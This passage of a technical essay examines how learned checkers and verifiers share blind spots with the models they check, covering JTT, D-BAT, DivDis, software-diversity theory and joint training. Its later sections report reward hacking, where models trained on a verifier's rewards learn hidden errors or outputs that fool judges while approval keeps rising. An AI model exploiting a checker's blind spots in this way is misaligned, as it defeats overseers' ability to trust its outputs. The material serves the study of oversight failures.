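| Sand, no tag | 50 | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| Failures shared with f | | | 950 | 500 | 500 |

The weighted checker has 450 fewer shared failures than the unweighted checker that learned f's rule. The 500 that remain are exposure, because that unweighted checker has them too. But the weighted checker has no fewer shared failures than the unweighted background-only checker, because the weights removed 450 on tagged cows and created 450 on untagged ones. The training data can't show which comparison is right, since both unweighted checkers make the same 500 mistakes on it.

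A similar shift happened with real networks on UrbanCars, where JTT reduced the harm from one misleading clue but increased the harm from the other. Other studies also suggest that one clue can reduce a model's reliance on another. *MiMu* (2025) reports that image models relied less on a misleading background when the training images also contained a misleading watermark.

A developer may also have trouble finding the second clue. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) tested a measure of how readily a network picks up a misleading clue. When the data contained two such clues, the measure failed to detect the one the network learned later, which in this example would be the ear tag. Many remedies rely on the assumption that networks learn misleading clues faster than real ones, or that the misleading ones are simpler. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature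 in the XOR Model* (2026) calls such assumptions tenuous.

Lee and colleagues also tested JTT after removing every waterbird on land and every landbird on water from the Waterbirds training images, so that no training example contradicted the misleading clue. On its worst group, an ordinary network was right 7.0% of the time and JTT 26.5%, while guessing would give 50%. If the same group was the worst for both, JTT would miss between 72% and 79% of the ordinary network's errors there. With the original data, which had some counterexamples, JTT's miss rate on waterbirds on land was at most 49%. We would expect this if weights help with familiar errors but do little about a clue that never failed in training.

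### What two software studies proved

The researchers who studied separately written programs in the 1980s later asked what happens when both programs go through the same tests. Popov and Littlewood (2004), in *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software*, extended Eckhardt and Lee's model to answer this. Let ξ(x, t) be the probability that a randomly chosen program still fails on input x after its developers have run test suite t and repaired the faults it revealed. Let ζ(x) be the average of ξ(x, t) over all the suites they might have used. If the developers test two such programs on separately chosen suites, then

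P(both fail on x) = ζ(x)².

If they use the same suite T for both programs, then

P(both fail on x) = ζ(x)² + Var(ξ(x, T)).

A variance is never negative, so sharing a test suite can't reduce the average number of joint failures and usually increases it. Suppose every program starts with the same fault on x, and half of the possible suites reveal it. The fault then survives in both programs a quarter of the time if they are tested on separate suites, and half of the time if they share one.

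For neural networks, the labelled data correspond to the test suite. If f and c learn from the same examples, an input missing from f's data is also missing from c's. The result therefore favours training c on examples from new sources over JTT's approach of reusing f's.

But the proof assumes that developers find and repair every fault a test triggers, and that repairs never create new faults. Under these assumptions, a program that handles an input correctly before testing still does so afterwards, so failures can't move to other inputs. Training a neural network on one example, however, can change its answers to others. The theorem supports using separate data, but it can't rule out side effects from training on errors.

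Popov and Littlewood point out that when tests take much more effort to write than to run, developers might do better to combine the two suites and run every test on both programs than to give each program its own suite. In the example above, combining the suites lowers each program's chance of failing from a half to a quarter, while the chance that both fail stays at a quarter. If the two programs fail on x because of different faults, the combined suite can also reduce joint failures. Similarly, a developer with new labelled data should usually add the data to c's original training set instead of replacing that set.

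Popov and Littlewood also studied *back-to-back testing*, in which developers run two programs on the same inputs and investigate only when the outputs differ. In the worst case, programs that fail together always give the same wrong output. Testing then makes each program more reliable without preventing any joint failures, and after enough testing the two programs fail on exactly the same inputs. A developer who collects f's errors only from inputs where f and c disagree runs the same risk, because shared failures are never included in the error set.

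These results treat links between two developments mostly as a problem. Salako and Strigini (2013), in *When does 'Diversity' in Development Reduce Common Failures?*, showed that some links help. They consider any uncertain event E that affects both developments, such as a changed deadline. If the two development methods have difficulty functions θ_A and θ_B, then

P(both fail on x) = θ_A(x) × θ_B(x) + Cov(θ_A(x; E), θ_B(x; E)),

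where θ_A(x; E) is the difficulty of x for method A once E has happened. A shorter deadline makes most inputs more difficult for both teams, so the covariance is positive. Salako and Strigini proved that with a positive covariance, it is better to replace the shared event with two independent ones that have the same probabilities. With a negative covariance, it is better to keep the link. They suggest looking for events that help one team on exactly the inputs where they hinder the other.

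Training a checker on f's errors is meant to create such a link. Suppose 10,000 questions include two kinds of hard question, 500 of each. Every network fails on all questions of one kind, and its random start determines which. If c trains independently of f, it fails on the same kind half of the time, so the two share 250 failures on average. If the developer sees which kind f fails on and trains c to get that kind right, c fails on the other kind and they share no failures. Each network is still wrong on 5% of questions. On any one hard question, the product of the two difficulties is 1/4 and the covariance is −1/4.

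The formula doesn't guarantee that training on errors will have this effect. Salako and Strigini have no general rule for when one team's influence on another helps, since the result depends on the probabilities involved. The developer can create a negative covariance only where f's failures are known. On unfamiliar inputs, the covariance could well be positive, because f and c often share a design and most of their training data.

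### Training two models to disagree

If the trouble is that no labelled example contradicts the misleading clue, unlabelled ones might help. Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, introduced a method called D-BAT that uses them. A first network trains in the ordinary way. A second network then trains on the same labelled data, but it also pays a penalty for agreeing with the first one on a set of unlabelled inputs. With the first network as f and the second as c, the penalty on a yes/no input is

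−α ln[p_f(yes) × p_c(no) + p_f(no) × p_c(yes)],

where α sets its strength. If f and c both give "yes" a probability of 0.9, the penalty is 1.71α. If c gives "yes" only 0.1, it drops to 0.20α.

Pagliardini and colleagues proved that this works in a simple case. Suppose colour and shape each predict the right answer perfectly in the training data, and f uses only colour. If colour and shape point to different answers on the unlabelled inputs, c does best by using only shape.

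In the experiments, some of the unlabelled inputs came from the same source as the test data and some from a different one. The table gives test accuracy. The first two data sets are artificial pictures that join a handwritten digit to a second image. In training, the digit always matches the second image, but in the test the digit is random and the correct label depends only on the second image. The third task is to find tumours in tissue images from a hospital that supplied no training data.

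| Task | Ordinary training | D-BAT, unlabelled inputs from the test source | D-BAT, unlabelled inputs from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit and clothing | 52.9% | 94.8% | 89.0% |
| Digit and vehicle | 50.0% | 73.3% | 58.0% |
| Tumours | 80.3% | 93.1% | 88.8% |

As with JTT, these accuracies put an upper limit on the miss rate. On the tumour images, f would be wrong 19.7% of the time. A checker that is wrong on 6.9% of images can miss at most 35% of f's errors, and one that is wrong on 11.2% can miss at most 57%. On pictures of everyday objects in a new style, D-BAT improved a single network's accuracy by less than one percentage point.

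Lee and colleagues' method, DivDis, trains two output layers on top of one shared network. Both must fit the labelled data, but their answers to the unlabelled inputs should be statistically independent. A person then labels a few of the inputs, usually 16, on which the two layers disagree most, and keeps the layer that gets more of them right. The table gives worst-group accuracy after Lee and colleagues removed all counterexamples from the training data. On the face photographs, the task was to recognise an open mouth and the misleading clue was lipstick.

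| Method | Waterbirds | Faces | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 50.0% | 50.0% | 33.3% |
| Ordinary training | 7.0% | 57.0% | 22.8% |
| JTT | 26.5% | 51.2% | 40.5% |
| Group DRO | 47.1% | 59.3% | 39.8% |
| DivDis | 82.4% | 85.6% | 71.5% |

On Waterbirds, a DivDis checker would miss at most 19% of the errors that the ordinary network makes in its worst group. Training two networks independently and keeping the better one gave only 36.0% worst-group accuracy, so most of the improvement came from training the networks to disagree. DivDis also depends less than JTT on knowing the blind spot. When developers tune for average accuracy on the original Waterbirds data, DivDis reaches 81.0% worst-group accuracy and JTT reaches 62.5%.

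The improvement was much smaller on a misleading clue that nobody had planted. Many X-rays of patients with a collapsed lung show the thin drain that doctors use to treat it, and a network can learn to look for the drain instead of the collapsed lung. Among patients without a drain, an ordinary network had an AUROC of 0.717 and DivDis had 0.737.

Disagreement can also make a checker worse. If f already relies on the real feature, forcing c to differ from it may make c pick up the misleading clue, and c's flags will then be false alarms wherever the clue fails. Too much disagreement also causes false alarms. Suppose f is right about 95% of the unlabelled inputs and answers "yes" to half of them. A checker whose answers were independent of f's would contradict f half of the time, so it would raise false alarms on at least 45% of all inputs. Pagliardini and colleagues reduced this risk by making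 α very small, and the best value on the tumour images was one in a million.

### Who supplies the right inputs?

Nobody has to label the extra inputs, or even know what the misleading clue is, but the inputs must include cases where the clue fails. In the cow example, D-BAT needs photographs of untagged cows. Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, varied the share of unlabelled inputs on which the clue still gives the right answer. D-BAT did best when this share was zero, and DivDis when it was one half. Accuracy fell by up to 30 percentage points away from these values, and changing the penalty strength or adding models did not make up for the loss.

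This also explains why the two methods' inventors disagree. Lee and colleagues object to demanding disagreement because a model could disagree with another on every input by reversing its answers, without using any new feature. Pagliardini and colleagues object that demanding independence can lead to the wrong rule when the clue fails on all the unlabelled inputs. Benoit and colleagues proved both objections right in a simple example with two features. If the clue fails on every unlabelled input, D-BAT finds the true rule and independence leads to a compromise between the rule and the clue. If the clue fails on half of them, independence finds the true rule and D-BAT's second model becomes the exact opposite of the first.

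A developer could take the unlabelled inputs from the system's ordinary use, since any clue that matters must fail on some of them. But the clue may fail on only 5% of those inputs, which is far from ideal for either method. As the share of inputs that fit the clue approaches 100%, both methods fall to the level of guessing. The developer could pick out the inputs where the clue fails, but that requires knowing the clue. The unlabelled inputs could also come from another source, but Pagliardini and colleagues warn that if the second network can easily tell them from the labelled ones, it can learn to disagree on anything that looks unlabelled. As a checker, it would then flag every input from the new source.

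The network's design and pretraining also matter. When Benoit and colleagues compared different choices, the second-best was often 10 to 20 points worse than the best. On Waterbirds without counterexamples, DivDis reached only 49.4% worst-group accuracy with the second-best choice, and going from two output layers to five didn't help. The best design also depended on the unlabelled inputs. With one set of images, D-BAT reached 89.2% accuracy with a simple network and 56.7% with a convolutional one. With another set, the simple network reached 55.4% and the convolutional one 77.0%.

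More disagreement between models can't replace good inputs. Benoit and colleagues proved that every pair of models in a large collection can disagree on at least half of the new inputs while no model does better than chance. Suppose the correct answer to each of two new inputs is "yes". One model could answer "no" to both, a second could answer "no" then "yes", and a third could answer "yes" then "no". Every pair differs on at least one input, but each model gets at most one right, which is no better than chance.

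### A test that would settle it

To test whether the shared failures disappear or move to unseen inputs, a developer would keep f fixed and train two checkers of the same size on the same examples, including f's known errors. Only one checker would give those errors extra weight, and both would get the same amount of tuning. The developer would also hold out whole sources of data, such as a hospital or a region, from all training and tuning.

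The checkers need equal false-alarm rates, or the one that flags more answers would look better simply because it flags more. A second solver can flag an answer whenever it gives f's answer a probability below some threshold, and the developer can adjust that threshold until both checkers flag the same share of f's correct answers. On a new source, it makes sense to compare the checkers once with the old thresholds, to see what would happen in use, and again with thresholds matched on the new source, to see which checker is better at finding errors.

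Each of f's errors on the held-out source then belongs in one of four groups.

| | Weighted checker catches it | Weighted checker misses it |
|---|---|---|
| Unweighted checker catches it | No shared failure | Relocated failure |
| Unweighted checker misses it | Removed failure | Remaining failure |

Some errors would fall into the "relocated" group by chance, because two networks with different random starts miss different inputs. The developer should therefore train several checkers of each type and also compare the unweighted ones with each other. If the weighted checker misses 30 errors that an unweighted one catches, and a second unweighted checker misses 28 that the first catches, the weighting has relocated hardly any errors.

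Earlier experiments covered only parts of this design. Faulkner and colleagues held out whole data sets, but did not train an equally large checker without the filters' errors for comparison. Han and Zhang tested their mentors on unfamiliar kinds of images, but reported balanced accuracy instead of miss rates. Wilder and colleagues compared two ways of training, but used too few pathology slides.

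The test needs many of f's errors. To tell a miss rate of 10% from one of 20%, with a 5% risk of a false positive and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, the number of errors needed for each checker is about

7.85 × (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 − 0.1)² ≈ 200.

This is for an unpaired test, which ignores whether the two checkers miss the same errors. A paired test runs both checkers on the same inputs and compares them error by error. It needs only about 75 errors if the weighted checker catches every error the unweighted one does, but still about 200 if their misses are independent. The table shows how many labelled inputs it takes to find that many errors.

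| f's error rate | Inputs for 200 errors | Inputs for 75 errors |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1,000 | 375 |
| 5% | 4,000 | 1,500 |
| 1% | 20,000 | 7,500 |
| 0.1% | 200,000 | 75,000 |

A new source may need fewer labelled inputs, because f will often have a higher error rate there. But miss rates on unfamiliar errors are probably higher too, and distinguishing a 60% miss rate from a 70% one in an unpaired test takes about 350 errors per checker. To learn how the checkers would do at a new hospital, it would also be better to collect 20 errors from each of ten hospitals than 200 from one.

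The developer can't reduce the labeling work by examining only the flagged answers, because the checker doesn't flag shared failures. Suppose the model f makes 500 errors on 10,000 inputs, and the checker c catches 450 of them and raises 475 false alarms. The 50 shared failures are among the 9,075 unflagged answers, and a person would have to check about 180 of those, on average, to find one.

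## What happens when the checked model is retrained?

So far f has stayed the same while the developer trained c. But developers keep updating their models, and each update changes which inputs the model gets wrong, so a checker trained on the old errors becomes less effective. Suppose f made 500 errors on 10,000 questions and c learned to catch all but 50 of them. A new version of f corrects 400 of the old errors but makes 200 new ones. If c misses 10% of the 100 remaining old errors and half of the new ones, the failures shared by both models rise from 50 to 110, even though f's total errors fall from 500 to 300.

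A better f may also make errors that are harder to spot. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of faulty verifiers, where a verifier is a checker whose verdicts are used as training rewards. In one experiment it cites, a verifier without an answer key missed 32% of the wrong answers from weaker models but 83% of those from stronger ones.

Some updates do less damage than this. Xiao and colleagues' shared error predictor worked about as well on language models that were not in its training data as on those that were. In *No Free Checker*, a survey of checkers for robots, Wan, Yue and colleagues (2026) conclude that how much is lost when a cheaper checker replaces human judgment depends on how far the checker's training data are from the data it later judges.

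### When the checker supplies the reward

The problem is worse when f trains on c's verdicts. In reinforcement learning, f writes several answers to each question, c scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. Errors that c catches become rarer because they get no reward, but those it approves are rewarded as much as correct answers.

Suppose 70% of f's answers are right, 25% contain a visible kind of error and 5% a hidden kind. The checker c approves 90% of the right answers, 10% of the visible errors and all of the hidden ones. In each round, the developer keeps the approved answers and retrains f to produce the three kinds in the same proportions as the approved set. The table shows 10,000 of f's answers after each round.

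| Round | Right | Visible errors | Hidden errors | Miss rate | Approved by c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7,000 | 2,500 | 500 | 25% | 70.5% |
| 1 | 8,936 | 355 | 709 | 70% | 87.9% |
| 2 | 9,153 | 40 | 807 | 96% | 90.5% |
| 3 | 9,104 | 4 | 892 | nearly 100% | 90.9% |
| 10 | 8,300 | 0 | 1,700 | 100% | 91.7% |
| 20 | 6,299 | 0 | 3,701 | 100% | 93.7% |

f improves at first because the visible errors almost disappear. After round 2 its accuracy falls, but c's approval keeps rising, so a developer who watched only c's verdicts would think that training was going well. c itself never changed. Its miss rate rose because training removed the errors it could catch.

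The share of right answers grows in a round only if the checker c approves right answers more often than wrong ones. With a false-alarm rate of 10%, the share stops growing once the miss rate passes 90%. If c had no false alarms, hidden errors would level off at about 6.7% of answers. False alarms waste reviewers' time, and in this setting they also make a hidden error a safer way to earn the reward than a right answer.

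### A weak verifier and an outside panel

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured this effect on medical and science questions. Each question came with a rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer, and a verifier decided which criteria the answer met. Before training, the weak verifier, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with a panel of stronger judges on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria. The strong verifier, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed on 92% in both subjects. The panel was three models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic that were not used in the training.

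With the weak verifier, the reward rose sharply while the panel's score improved much less and then levelled off. Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues measured the share of the verifier's newly credited criteria that all three panel judges rejected.

| Subject | Weak verifier, start | Weak verifier, end | Strong verifier, throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 39% | 65% | 15–21% |
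| Science | 63% | 75% | 19–28% |

A wrong credit is a failure by both the model and the verifier, at least in the panel's judgement, because the model did not meet the criterion and the verifier approved it anyway. The strong verifier gave rewards close to the panel's scores but still gave many wrong credits. On a separate medical benchmark, the model trained with the weak verifier peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450.

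A developer might use one checker to reward f during retraining and keep another to check f's answers in use. That works only if the second checker doesn't have the same blind spots. The weak verifier gave about seven times as many wrong credits as the strong one, but the two made nearly the same mix of mistakes. For example, both often credited an answer that met only part of a criterion. Gupta and Joshi also describe a study in which models trained with reasoning judges learned to write answers that fooled the stronger judge used for evaluation.

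### Random and systematic errors

Other experiments suggest that training can tolerate many wrong verdicts. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to write Python programs. They grouped the model's attempts by problem and reversed every test result in randomly chosen groups. With 20% of groups reversed, the final score was within one percentage point of the score with no reversals, although the 95% interval extends to a loss of 2.9 points. The loss was about two points at 30% and substantial from 40%.

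Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, explain why such noise does less harm than a blind spot. A verifier's error is *random* if its probability depends only on whether the answer is right, and *systematic* if it also depends on another feature of the question or answer, such as the answer's format. f can learn to trigger systematic errors but not random ones, so only the frequency of systematic errors changes as f trains.

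If m is the miss rate and a the false-alarm rate, a right answer earns an average reward of 1 − a and a wrong one earns m. The difference is

J = 1 − m − a.

Random errors with m = 0.3 and a = 0.1 reduce J from 1 to 0.6, so f learns more slowly but still in the right direction. At J = 0 the reward is unrelated to whether an answer is right, and below 0 it favours wrong answers. J equals 1 − 2η, where η is the reweighted error from the discussion of boosting. In the example with hidden errors, J falls from 0.65 to −0.1 because training f changes m.

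Plesner and colleagues drew new noise every time a problem came up, so there was no fixed pattern of errors for their model to learn. They also replaced the tests with language models that predicted whether each test would pass. The best score was 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter verifier and 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter one, compared with 0.900 with real tests. These were single runs, and the two verifiers differed in the number and kind of errors they made.

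Egashira and colleagues planted systematic errors in a perfect checker for arithmetic. Systematic false alarms mostly just delayed learning. Even when the checker rejected every answer written in English, the models found ways around the rule and then improved.

Misses planted in the checker did lasting damage. When the checker approved answers that were close to the right number, its miss rate rose to nearly 100% by about step 50. Almost every answer then earned the same reward, and f stopped improving. In other runs, the checker approved any answer that contained a chosen word. Gupta and Joshi report that accuracy reached 64.3% with one such word and 0.6% with another, compared with 85.6% with a perfect checker. The first word fitted easily into correct working, while the second went with a style of answer that was usually wrong.

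The checker's miss rate at the start of retraining did not predict how much f's accuracy would suffer. A checker that accepts near misses only above the right number, or only below it, accepts half the range of wrong answers that it would if it accepted them on both sides. But f ended up less accurate with the one-sided checker, probably because the one-sided reward pushed its answers in one direction. A developer therefore can't choose a checker for training just by measuring its miss rate on f's current errors.

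Gupta and Joshi find the same broad pattern across the studies they review, but the evidence is narrow because 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used one from the Qwen family.

### Training the checker alongside the model

The obvious remedy is to retrain c on f's current failures. In the example, hidden errors make up 17% of f's errors at the start and 95% after two rounds, so a new error set consists mostly of errors that c misses. If retraining reduces the share of hidden errors that c approves to 10%, one more round cuts f's error rate from 8.5% to 1.0%.

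Real experiments also support training the checker on current data. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) found that reward models, which score answers during training, gave poor training results if they were accurate only on other models' outputs. In *Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap* (2026), a frozen verifier's error rate rose as the model it judged improved. Updating both models lowered the verifier's error rate and gave better results on all five benchmarks.

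*RL Tango* (2025) trains two language models this way on mathematics problems with known answers. One model, f, writes solutions in steps, and the other, c, judges each step and the whole solution. After a short warm-up for c, the method repeats this loop:

1. f writes five solutions to each problem in a batch.
2. c judges every step of each solution.
3. f earns a reward of 1 if its final answer matches the answer key. Each of its K steps also earns 1/K if c approves it and −1/K if not.
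4. Training makes the solutions and steps with above-average rewards more likely. f goes through steps 1 to 4 three times.
5. f writes new solutions, and c gives a verdict on each. c earns a reward when its verdict on the whole solution agrees with the answer key, plus a smaller one for following the required format.
6. c trains once on these rewards, and the loop starts again.

The answer key limits how far f can go wrong. The weight of c's judgements in f's training starts at 10% and falls towards 0.1%, so training gives f little reward for satisfying c.

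Early in training, most of the solutions from the checked model f were wrong, and the checker c learned to reject everything. The remedy was to reverse the error weighting and give more weight to correct solutions, because they were rare. Each solution's weight is proportional to one over the square root of the number of solutions in its class. If 90% of solutions are wrong, each correct one counts three times as much as a wrong one. Under AdaBoost's balance, which gives each class half the total weight, it would count nine times as much.

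*Cooper* (Hong, Yan and colleagues, 2025) compares joint training with a frozen checker. The checker is a reward model that is given the correct answer and scores f's solution. In joint training, after each update of f, the reward model trains on pairs of solutions. Each pair contains a solution by f that a rule-based program has confirmed is right and a copy that a language model has altered to make it wrong. The reward model therefore adapts to changes in how f writes, but it doesn't train on f's own errors. The table shows average accuracy on five mathematics tests.

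| Source of f's reward | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 54.9% | 38.5% |
| Frozen reward model | 29.2% | 24.8% |
| Rule-based program | 57.5% | 42.2% |
| Reward model trained alongside f | 58.0% | 42.7% |

(The 29.2% is the average of the five published scores. The paper prints 38.9%, which doesn't match them.)

When the reward model was frozen, the reward rose almost to its maximum while accuracy collapsed. Joint training prevented this, but was only half a point better than using the rule-based program alone. On a fixed set of test solutions, the reward model was 89.4% accurate before joint training and stayed around 89.7% during it, so a developer relying on that test would have had almost no warning that the frozen version was about to fail.

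### Did errors fall on an outside judge?

Hong and colleagues tested the checked model, f, on new problems that had their own answer keys, and so did *RL Tango*. In *RL Tango*, joint training gave an average accuracy of 46.1% on five mathematics tests, compared with 37.0% for the same model trained on the answer key alone. On four tests of other kinds of reasoning, the figures were 61.1% and 57.6%.

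The evidence about c is weaker. On ProcessBench, a set of solutions with their faulty steps marked, Tango's checker scored 43.9 out of 100, compared with 42.1 for the best earlier reward model of similar size. The score combines accuracy on faulty and on sound solutions, so it isn't a miss rate, but the checker clearly still made many mistakes.

A simple puzzle, joining the last letters of several words, allows a closer look because a program can check every step. When the model f and its checker c both trained, f's accuracy and c's score on f's current solutions kept rising on new puzzles. When f stayed fixed, c soon stopped improving. When c stayed fixed, f ended up less accurate than with no checker. The rising scores suggest that c kept up with f, but c's score again combines misses and false alarms, so a drop in false alarms could hide a rising miss rate.

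Joint training without an answer key is harder to judge. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a reward model learns from people's choices between pairs of answers, but used a large model in place of the people. In each of four rounds, f wrote new pairs, the large model chose between them, and a new reward model trained on the choices. Long training with the first reward model pushed f's score from the large model below zero, but by the fourth round the score stayed positive. The gains flattened after three rounds, and a small gap between the reward and the large model's score remained after four. Because the large model also supplied the labels, its scores were not an independent check on f.

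### Labels, forgetting and cycles

Each round needs new trusted labels. These are easy to get from an answer key, but human judgements take more work, and more of them are needed as f improves because its errors become rarer. The developer also has to label answers that c didn't flag, since these include the failures that f and c share.

Occasional trusted verdicts can protect f's training without making c more accurate. Egashira and colleagues used a perfect checker on every tenth training step and the faulty one on the rest. This mostly restored f's progress where it had stalled, but preventing a collapse required the perfect checker on every second step. In most cases the faulty checker still ended up approving nearly everything f wrote, because f had learned to write outputs that passed both checkers. The faulty checker would therefore have been almost useless for catching f's remaining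 errors.

Some methods try to economise on retraining or labels:

- *Backpropagating Verifier Rewards Through Continuous Flow Language Models* (2026) regularly tests its learned critic on the newest verified outputs and gives it extra training if its ranking of them falls below a set standard.
- Mahmoud and colleagues compared how probable f's answers were with and without the rubric in view. This signal peaked within 100 steps of the panel's score in all four runs, so it could tell a developer when to stop without asking any judge.
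- *Sci-CoE* (2026) starts with a small number of labels and then trains solver and verifier together without correct answers.

The last approach is the riskiest for a checker because it has no outside answer to correct an error that both models accept. Gupta and Joshi describe a related case in which training treated the model's own majority answer as correct. The share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within 260 steps while the reward kept rising.

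A checker that trains only on the newest failures can forget the old ones. Wolf and colleagues got the best results by training each reward model on the data from all rounds so far. With 1,000 new examples per round, this means training on 10,000 examples over four rounds, counting repeats, instead of 4,000. JTT also lost accuracy when it recomputed its error set often. Restarting f from its original version each round was most reliable, because a model that had learned to exploit one reward model often failed to recover under the next. But restarting also discards f's progress.

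The two models could end up in a cycle if c forgets how to catch earlier errors. Suppose f makes one kind of hidden error until c learns to catch it, then shifts to a second kind. If c trains only on the second kind and forgets the first, f can return to the first. Keeping the old data should prevent this if c can learn both kinds at once. Wolf and colleagues raise such cycles as an open question, and four rounds are too few to rule them out.

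Old data can't prepare c for errors that f has not yet made. In a study that Gupta and Joshi cite, retraining a judge on inputs it had wrongly approved reduced its wrong approvals during f's training from an average of 655 to 42 and prevented every collapse. A new search still found inputs that the retrained judges wrongly approved 9–31% of the time. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) builds this search into the training by having a generator learn to write subtle mistakes while the reward model learns to catch them. This improved results by an average of 3.4 percentage points over other ways of training such models, but the generator's mistakes may differ from f's later ones.
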